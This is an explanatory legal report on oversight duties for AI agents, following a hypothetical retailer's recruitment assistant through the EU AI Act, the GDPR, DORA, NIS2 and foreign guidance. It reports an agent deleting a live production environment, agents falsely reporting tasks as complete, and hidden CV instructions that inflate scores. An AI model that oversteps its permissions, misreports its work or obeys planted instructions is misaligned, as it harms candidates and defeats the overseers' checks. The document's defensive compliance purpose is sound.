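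Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. This duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use most kinds of Annex III system, and to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes who the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, and how it will implement human oversight "according to the instructions for use". A weakness in the instructions can therefore carry over into the assessment.

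A town council that bought the same recruitment assistant would need to do this, but the retailer would not. Tech Policy Press criticises the exclusion of private employment systems, and also objects that the assessment is periodic when agents need continuous monitoring. The second objection is a bit too strong, because a deployer must update the assessment if it considers any part out of date. For example, if an update to the assistant removed the approval point, the council would have to revise its description of oversight. But it would have to notice the update first, and the description isn't evidence that the oversight works.

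The retailer could still use the oversight part voluntarily. Listing the supervisors, their powers and their checks on a page would quickly show if nobody had the job of comparing summaries with CVs.

### Stopping an agent that has no safe state

Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati argue in Tech Policy Press that Article 14 treats halting a system as straightforward, but an agent that places orders or makes transactions may take irreversible actions and may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. They cite Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon that deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage that a stop button could not have prevented once the deletion was complete.

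The retailer would have this problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a recruiter presses "stop" when the assistant has processed 150 of the night's 400 applications. The remaining 250 are unaffected for now, but some of the first 150 candidates have already read their rejections. Another candidate may have an interview invitation but no entry in the recruiter's calendar, because the assistant halted between the two actions. The software has stopped, but not obviously in a safe state.

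The main reply comes from the wording of Article 14, which requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and requires the provider to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act also allows a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button. A vendor can hold an email until a recruiter approves it instead of inventing a way to recall it from somebody's inbox.

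This flexibility doesn't seem to let a vendor avoid effective oversight by arguing that no stop function is proportionate because none would reverse the agent's actions. The basic requirement in Article 14(1), that people can effectively oversee the system, isn't qualified by proportionality. The words "when technically feasible" apply only to measures the provider builds in. If a vendor can't build a useful stop for a particular action, the better reading is that it has to find another effective measure, and if there isn't one, it shouldn't let the agent take that action alone. Oversight should also increase with the agent's autonomy, since the measures have to be commensurate with it.

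The law firm Bristows suggests controlling each type of action according to its risk and reversibility. Routine actions would run automatically and be logged, more significant ones would go to a named approver, and the most serious or irreversible ones would need sign-off or be blocked. The software around the agent would enforce the wait for approval, because the agent might not follow an instruction to wait. At the retailer, a new score could go straight into the database, but a person would have to approve a rejection first.

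Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise the Act for framing oversight mainly as human attention and neglecting technical infrastructure such as logging and anomaly detection. This is only partly fair, since Article 12 makes automatic logging compulsory and under Article 14 supervisors should be able to detect anomalies. They are right that the Act doesn't define a safe state, and a vendor's engineers need something more precise than "proportionate". They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly. The July 2026 amendments also added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must write guidelines, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' obligations as planned for 2026. Until such documents settle the point, the retailer could ask the vendor exactly what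 happens to a half-processed application when somebody presses "stop".

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the delay is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

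| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy (Article 4) and most of the bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50, such as disclosing a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses such as recruitment, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
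| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 |

Schnurr's hospital would therefore have until August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because they are medical devices.

An exception for older systems may matter more to the retailer than the delay. If a high-risk system was on the market before its date in the table, the Act applies to its provider and deployers only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recital on this grace period, the system counts as on the market from when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A retailer that buys an old, unchanged product in 2029 might therefore have no duties under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

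This exception may not last long for a product like the recruitment assistant. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, but the legal text says "significant changes in their designs" and doesn't define the phrase. Replacing the hosted model could well qualify. If the vendor did that in January 2028 without telling anyone, the retailer could immediately take on the full set of deployer duties without knowing it. Relying on the exception would be unwise for software that several companies keep changing.

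### AI literacy now

Article 4 already applies to the retailer and covers every AI system, high-risk or not. Until July 2026, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who use AI. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amended text still places a duty on companies, although Cooley describes the duty as shifting towards the Commission and member states, which must support companies' efforts.

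The retailer still has to consider its recruiters' experience, how they will use the assistant, and the candidates it will affect. An optional webinar might satisfy the new Article 4 for occasional users, but it is unlikely to be enough for the supervisors once Article 26 applies. That article requires them to have the *necessary* competence and training, and the July amendments didn't weaken that requirement.

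### Penalties

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €8 million could pay at most €240,000. The amendments extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. Providers face the same maximums if they fail to make oversight possible under Article 14.

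Articles 4 and 27 aren't on the list of provisions that carry these fines. Member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so breaching either article could have consequences that vary by country. A national authority will supervise most deployers, including the retailer. The EU's AI Office takes over mainly when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system. It can then also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of provisions outside the list.

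A deployer that breaches Article 26 is liable for the fine even if a supplier's fault contributed to the breach. But authorities must consider the deployer's degree of responsibility, the measures it took, whether it was negligent, and whether it was the one to report the problem. A retailer that noticed a gap in the instructions, asked the vendor about it in writing, and had recruiters read the cover letters while it waited for an answer would have a good case for a smaller fine or none.

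## Finding the oversight duties that apply outside the AI Act's high-risk rules

The retailer's recruiters are using the assistant now, but most of Article 26 won't apply to them until December 2027. It will never apply to many other uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot that answers customers' questions about returns or a tool that drafts product descriptions. Other laws already cover all these uses. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU has no dedicated rules for AI agents, but overlapping laws on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and liability apply to them.

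None of those laws contains a general duty of human oversight like the one in the AI Act, but they require something similar indirectly. Data protection law gives people a right to a human decision in some cases, and cybersecurity law makes directors answerable for technology suppliers. The detailed guidance on supervising generative AI is mostly voluntary, so a retailer that followed only that guidance could have a thorough oversight policy and still miss a legal deadline.

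### When a recruiter's decision counts as human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the retailer today. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is online recruitment without any human intervention. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

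An employer can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter click "send" on every rejection, according to the European data protection authorities' 2018 joint guidelines on automated decisions. Under these guidelines, human review should be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender that received the score turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score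 led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

The ruling doesn't specify how much a person must do for their involvement to count. It concerned loans, but its reasoning seems to apply equally to recruitment scores. If the retailer's recruiters reject almost everyone below the shortlist cut-off without opening the CV, the score probably amounts to the decision. Article 22 applied to SCHUFA, which produced the score, but the recruitment vendor scores candidates on the retailer's behalf, so responsibility here more likely stays with the retailer.

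A high rate of agreement between recruiters and the score is weak evidence either way, because it could mean that the score is accurate or that the recruiters are careless. Stronger evidence would be that recruiters opened the CV, spent some time on it, and occasionally changed the result and recorded why. At five minutes per application, reviewing 400 applications a day would take the retailer's recruiters about 33 hours, which is more than four full-time people's work.

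A retailer with fewer recruiters could try to rely on the contract exception. The authorities' guidelines accept that a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications for one position may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The retailer's roughly 146,000 applications a year are spread across many vacancies, so its argument is weaker. Rejected candidates could still ask for a person to review the decision.

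Candidates can also ask for an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that regards this information as a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The vendor's wish to keep its system prompt confidential therefore doesn't by itself decide whether the information is disclosed. If only the vendor can give the explanation, the retailer should check that it will before promising one to candidates.

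### Suppliers, security and the 72-hour notice

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the recruitment assistant, the retailer is the controller, the vendor is a processor and the model company is probably a sub-processor. The enrichment company may be a controller in its own right, because it decides what to collect about people before the retailer requests any data.

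Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a contract that limits them to the controller's documented instructions. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The processor must also impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it stays fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

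This gives the retailer one of its few existing legal means of influencing the supply chain. The vendor must tell the retailer before switching to another model company that will receive candidates' CVs. But the rule covers only changes in who receives the data, so the vendor needn't tell the retailer when the same model company replaces its model with a new version, even though that may change more scores than switching companies would.

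Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing it. The three permissions that together allowed one applicant's CV to trigger an email about another would be a security problem under this article. An IT department that tested each plugin separately would have trouble arguing that its tests covered this problem.

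Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller has to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller also has to tell the people affected. A processor has to tell the controller "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. The authorities' guidance treats the controller as aware once the processor has informed it, so the 72 hours start then. Suppose the vendor discovers on Monday at 9 a.m. that a library has leaked the database password and tells the retailer on Wednesday at 9 a.m. The retailer then has until Saturday at 9 a.m. to notify the authority, at least five days after the leak.

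The retailer might also find a leak itself, as a mail administrator could have done with the impostor Postmark plugin. Meeting the deadline then depends on how quickly a recruiter or administrator who sees something odd can reach the person who reports breaches. Many organisations have never told the people who supervise their AI systems who that person is.

### What financial companies' boards must do about suppliers

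The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. The retailer isn't one of these, but suppose it has a licensed subsidiary that issues store cards. The subsidiary uses the same recruitment assistant and has a chatbot that handles disputed payments.

DORA's Article 5 makes the management body, usually the board, ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. The body must approve and oversee the arrangements for managing that risk and periodically review the policy on outside technology suppliers. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

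Under Article 28, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses a supplier, and must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. A model rented through an API appears to count as a technology service, since the definition covers digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the firm also needs an exit strategy and a contract with rights of access, inspection and audit.

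The payment chatbot might support a critical or important function under DORA if customers had no other way to dispute a charge. Recruitment probably doesn't qualify as one, so the recruitment assistant would be in the register, but the board might never discuss it. DORA covers whether the service is secure and keeps running, so a chatbot that is always available but gives customers wrong answers could cause the firm more trouble under other laws than under DORA.

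### NIS2 and direct suppliers

NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors, along with some smaller ones. The list includes energy, transport, health, online marketplaces and wholesale food distributors, but not ordinary shops, so whether the retailer is covered depends on what else it does. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to turn the directive into national law and many were late, so a company operating in several countries has to check the law in each.

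Article 21 requires these organisations to manage security in their supply chains. They have to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, the quality of its products and its security practices. The vendor and the enrichment company are the retailer's direct suppliers, but the model company isn't, so the retailer would mostly be checking how well the vendor checks the model company. LiteLLM's compromise began with a tool that its maintainers used to test their releases, and an assessment of direct suppliers can easily miss that kind of problem.

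Management has to approve the security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training, and Article 20 of NIS2 requires member states to ensure that managers can be held liable for breaches. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. One compromised plugin could therefore start two legal deadlines at once, and the reports may go to different authorities. Steptoe advises that organisations under NIS2 may need to include their AI agents in their overall cybersecurity planning, rather than leave them to whichever department bought them.

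### Whether the data omnibus has changed these rules

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act came from one half of a larger simplification package. The other half, often called the data omnibus, is not yet law. It would amend the GDPR and, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), NIS2. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council was heading into three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission.

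The proposal could matter a lot to the retailer. The European Commission wanted to give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and to require notice only when the risk to people is high. It also wanted to rewrite Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's early compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes a new approach to incident reporting as part of the Council's October position.

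An organisation should keep working to the 72-hour deadline and the existing Article 22 until the institutions adopt a final text and it starts to apply. Building an incident procedure around the longer deadline now would be risky and bring no real benefit, because a procedure that meets the 72-hour deadline would also meet a 96-hour one.

### A chatbot's answer and the company that pays for it

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and claimed the reduction within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

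In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot's answers were accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, or roughly C$812 with interest and fees.

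The well-known case was only a small claim and doesn't bind courts in Canada or Europe. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology or who supplied it. If the retailer's customer-service chatbot promises a refund that the returns policy excludes, the customer can pursue the retailer much more easily than the vendor or the model company, and a link to the correct policy may not protect the retailer.

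The decision also suggests roughly what supervision is for in a low-risk system. Someone could have tested the chatbot's answers about bereavement fares against the policy and repeated the test when the chatbot or the policy changed, though nobody expects an employee to approve each answer. Such testing would be evidence of reasonable care.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Products released before then stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it wasn't careless, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

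A rejected job candidate would gain little from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The candidate would have to rely on equality, data protection or employment law.

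Schnurr's hypothetical hospital is a much better fit. If an alarm failed to sound because a risk score had changed its meaning, an injured patient could claim against the manufacturer of the defective system. Proving which system was defective could be very hard, so courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that their own updates introduce after the sale.

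The directive has no rule on human oversight. A nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, can become a manufacturer itself. An organisation that adds its own plugins should therefore consider whether this applies to it, along with the similar question under the AI Act.

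### NIST's supplier controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. Both are voluntary. A retailer anywhere could use two entries in the profile that deal with suppliers.

GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies that address the risks from third parties, including infringement of their intellectual property. The suggested actions include keeping lists of approved AI suppliers and of every third party with access to the organisation's content, and assessing suppliers according to the intended use. Assessing by intended use is useful because the retailer might reasonably accept a text generator for product descriptions from a company it wouldn't trust with CVs.

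GOVERN 6.2 covers contingency plans for when high-risk third-party data or systems fail. It suggests deciding who is responsible for responding to an incident, rehearsing the plan regularly, monitoring suppliers' systems while they are in use, and testing the fallback, which may be manual processing. Testing the fallback would show whether the retailer could cope if it had to suspend the assistant.

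The two entries barely cover the recruiter's own judgement, which the profile leaves to other parts of the framework. They are most useful for reducing the organisation's dependence on a supplier, which gives supervisors a realistic option to stop.

### Colorado after the repeal

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, an analysis by the law firm Constangy, describes it as a narrower law on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with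 penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The law applies to consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, so it does not bind anyone yet. A pending court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision about a consumer, a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely". A recruiter who reads every CV and gives some weight to an automated score has probably made a human decision under Article 22, but the score may still have materially influenced the result. So an organisation that operates in both places can't assume that one well-run approval point takes it outside both laws.

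### US banks

The main US guidance on model risk for banks excludes generative AI. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April, replaced supervisory guidance from 2011. A footnote puts generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the agencies still expect a bank's own governance practices to determine the controls for them. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

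Its section on vendors is still useful for a generative system. Suppliers may withhold their code, data or methods, but sound practice is to understand the product's design and performance as far as possible and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. A junior recruiter usually has neither the independence nor the influence, which is a reason to have someone else review the system as a whole.

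The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for OCC examiners, using "super intelligence" as the new official term for artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

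Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The two are close to Baum and Laux's gate and switch. A monitor who has a stop button but sees payments only after they have gone out would not meet the second definition, because they lack the practical ability to intervene. The framework sets no new expectations for banks.

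The guidance on suppliers is also changing. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a September proposal to replace the agencies' 2023 guidance, with comments due by 16 November. The 2023 guidance, which stays in place until the agencies finalise the new version, calls for a complete inventory of supplier relationships. The proposal says that an inventory "may be useful" and lets banks leave out many relationships that pose limited risk. This seems a mistake for AI systems, because a quickly connected plugin can look low-risk until it can read customers' files. Banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities.

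None of this guidance is binding, but a bank can't safely ignore it. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners now ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. Regulators can still take action against a bank for weak controls that amount to an unsafe practice or a breach of law.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority issued Updated Model AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports an update on 20 May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The framework applies whether an organisation builds its own agents or gets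 them from someone else.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting the risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The framework recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data before deciding where a person should approve its actions, which reduces the number of approvals needed. This order makes sense for a system like the recruitment assistant. If the assistant can email only the candidate whose file is open, a recruiter no longer needs to check every recipient.

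### The sources compared

A retailer with no financial subsidiary and no online marketplace can probably ignore DORA and NIS2, except as a source of questions to ask suppliers. Its binding duties today come mainly from the GDPR and ordinary liability for the information its systems give people.

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Human oversight | Suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Binding | A real human decision, or safeguards that include human intervention | Written contracts, control over sub-processors, prompt notice of breaches |
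| DORA | Binding on financial firms | Board oversight of technology risk; no rule on individual outputs | Contract register; audit rights and exit plans for important functions |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law in listed sectors | Management approves and oversees security measures | Security checks on direct suppliers |
| *Moffatt* | Small-claims decision in one Canadian province | Reasonable care that answers are accurate | The tribunal didn't consider them |
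| Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | No direct duty | Makers of products and components are liable for defects |
| NIST's profile, GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2 | Voluntary | Named owners for incidents; manual fallback | Approved-supplier lists, risk assessments, contingency plans |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Human review of consequential decisions | Developers also have transparency and record-keeping duties |
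| US banking guidance | Non-binding; third-party text under revision | Approval or active monitoring, according to the consequences | Continued checks on vendors; the bank stays liable |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Meaningful human accountability and approval points | Covers agents from third parties |

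## Matching each risk to a duty, a responsible party and evidence

The retailer now has an inventory of components, an idea of how each one can fail and a set of legal duties. A duty table combines them in one place. Each row starts with one failure of one component, then records who must deal with it, who is able to, and how the retailer could prove that somebody did. The most useful rows are often those where one company has the duty to deal with the failure and a different company has the power to do it.

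### Working from actions to laws

The legal columns are easier to fill in if the retailer starts from what each component does. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 paper written mainly for providers, takes this approach. It sorts agents into nine categories and lists each one's actions, the outside systems it touches and the laws those actions trigger. A recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections, so it is high-risk under the AI Act and triggers the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. An agent of the same design that summarises meeting notes triggers only transparency duties under the Act.

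The paper suggests asking whether each tool an agent can use processes personal data, works with a connected product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. All of the retailer's plugins process personal data, so the GDPR applies. The other answers are no, but the answer about publishing content would change if someone let the assistant post vacancies on a social network. If the email plugin reads candidates' replies, the retailer also has to check the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of messages separately from the GDPR.

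These questions belong to a twelve-step sequence. Steps 0 to 2 establish whether the product is an AI system, who is responsible for the model inside it and whether it is high-risk. Steps 3 to 7 cover quality management, risk management, data governance, the design of logging and human oversight, and cybersecurity. Steps 8 and 9 cover the Cyber Resilience Act and other laws, respectively. Step 10 is the conformity assessment, and step 11 is monitoring after the sale.

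The paper calls a full inventory of the agent's actions the provider's foundational task, so it is slightly odd that the inventory comes only at step 9. Adam Leon Smith, one of the authors, gives better advice in a short summary, also called *AI Agents Under EU Law*, where he tells providers to make the inventory first and then classify the system. As a deployer, the retailer mainly needs the inventory and the steps on classification, oversight and monitoring. If the enrichment plugin made it a provider, it would need all twelve steps.

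### Filling in the table

The retailer can limit the table to failures that could change a candidate's score, expose candidates' data or cause something to be sent in the retailer's name. A table of every possible failure would be too long to use.

"Who holds the duty" means the party a regulator could pursue. "Who has the power to act" means whoever could change or stop the component today without asking anyone else. Article 26 binds the retailer, so the duty column names the retailer rather than the recruiter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal scholar's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically prevent.

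In the table below, the AI Act duties apply to recruitment from 2 December 2027, and the GDPR duties apply now.

| Component and failure | What the supervisor would see | Duty engaged | Who holds the duty | Who has the power to act | Evidence of compliance | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model: new version under the same name | Nothing in one application; shortlisting rates drift | Monitoring (AI Act, Art. 26); accuracy (Art. 15) | Retailer monitors; vendor keeps the system accurate | Model company; vendor can switch models | Daily scores for a fixed set of test CVs | Retailer can't refuse the change |
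| Email plugin: hijacked version copies emails to an outsider | Nothing on screen; a strange address in the mail logs | Security and breach notice (GDPR, Arts. 32 and 33) | Retailer and vendor | Vendor can replace it; retailer's administrator can cut its access | Mail-log alerts; time of the breach report | Nobody can recall the copies |
| CV: hidden instruction raises the score | A score the CV doesn't deserve | Resistance to manipulation (Art. 15); competent supervisors (Art. 26) | Vendor; retailer | Vendor can add defences; retailer can limit permissions | Test results; record of scores that recruiters changed | Some false scores will get through |
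| Logs: vendor holds the detailed record | The final score and summary | Monitoring and log-keeping (Arts. 19 and 26) | Retailer monitors; each keeps the logs it controls | Vendor and model company | Full reconstruction of one application the retailer picks | Retailer must monitor without the traces |
| CV-enrichment plugin, added by the retailer: attaches the wrong person's record | A job history that doesn't match the CV | Relevant input data (Art. 26); accurate personal data (GDPR, Art. 5) | Retailer; probably the enrichment company too, under the GDPR | Retailer can disconnect it; enrichment company can correct it | Weekly checks on volunteers; vendor's written answer about its assessment | Retailer can't inspect the code and may be a provider |
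| Summarising agent: drops a candidate's explanation | A tidy file with an unexplained career gap | Disclosure of known limits (Art. 13); monitoring (Art. 26) | Vendor; retailer | Vendor can change the agent; recruiter can open the letter | Weekly comparison of summaries with letters | A sample misses rare omissions |
| Orchestration layer: an update skips the approval point | An empty approval queue | Effective oversight (Art. 14); a real human decision (GDPR, Art. 22) | Vendor; retailer | Vendor can restore it; retailer's administrator can block sending | Daily count of approved emails against sent ones | The count comes after the emails |
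| Open-source library: malicious release steals access keys | A notice from the vendor, or an outage | Security and breach notice (GDPR, Arts. 32 and 33) | Vendor and retailer | Library's maintainers; vendor can replace the keys | Exact version in each build; date of the new keys | Maintainers owe the retailer nothing comparable |

### The changed model version, step by step

Suppose the model company replaces the hosted model with a new version under the same name. The vendor wrote its system prompt for the old version, and the new version scores short CVs slightly more harshly. A recruiter who looks at one application sees a plausible score with plausible reasons.

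An analyst who looks at totals has a better chance, but it takes time. If the assistant normally shortlists 20% of 400 daily applications, the average is 80 a day, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. If the rate falls to 17%, a daily total of 68 looks like an ordinary quiet day. After five days, the total is 340 instead of 400. The standard deviation for 2,000 applications is about 18, so a shortfall of 60 is unlikely to arise by chance. The mix of vacancies also varies from week to week, so the analyst may need more than five days.

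The retailer could find out sooner by running the same 50 invented CVs through the assistant every morning. Because the CVs never change, a clear shift in their scores points to a change in the assistant. Scores may vary a little between runs even when the assistant hasn't changed, so the analyst should first collect a few weeks of normal results.

The next two columns cover duties. The retailer has to monitor the assistant, and the vendor has to keep it accurate. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that a model company must give technical information to the companies that build its model into their systems. Here that company is the vendor, so the retailer may not get the information unless the vendor passes it on.

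The model company has most of the power because it chooses the date. The vendor may be able to stay on the old version for a while or switch to another model, but the retailer's only option is to stop relying on the scores.

The best evidence is therefore the records the retailer can produce on its own: the dated test results, the name of the analyst who read them, and the message sent to the vendor when the results changed. If a change is large enough to show up in one morning's results, the daily test reduces the number of people scored before anyone notices it from about 2,000 to about 400. Recruiters would still have to recheck those 400.

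### The hidden instruction, step by step

A recruiter opens a CV that looks normal and sees a high score. As with a backdoored model, the recruiter can notice the problem only by reading the CV. If the shortlist has 20 places, the person harmed is the candidate who should have come twentieth, who is rejected and has no reason to suspect anything.

The vendor must make the system resistant to manipulation by outsiders, and the retailer must appoint recruiters who can question a score. If the instruction could also make the assistant reveal other applicants' data, both companies have security duties under the GDPR.

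The retailer can do more here than it might expect, because it controls the assistant's permissions. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" for agents. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes it, an agent should have human oversight if it handles untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes actions that affect people, all at the same time. The retailer's assistant does all three, but it has to read strangers' CVs and needs the applicants' files, so the easiest permission to change is email.

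If the assistant's account can create drafts but can't send them, a hidden instruction can't cause an email to be sent unless a recruiter approves the draft without reading it. The restriction has to be set in the account's permissions, because a line in the system prompt would not be enough.

The evidence for this row would include a dated export of the account's permissions, the vendor's results from tests with planted instructions, and a record of which scores recruiters changed and why. If recruiters had changed none of the 73,000 scores from the past six months, that would suggest nobody was reading the CVs. The remaining gap is that some false scores would still go undetected.

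### Choosing evidence that could show a failure

Good evidence looks different when someone has neglected the duty. A recruiter can hold a training certificate without reading any CVs. A timestamped approval log is better evidence, because 400 approvals in ten minutes would show that the recruiter wasn't reading the CVs properly.

The evidence should also come from outside the assistant where possible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study in which some deployed agents reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed it wasn't. The email service's count of sent messages is therefore more reliable than the assistant's account.

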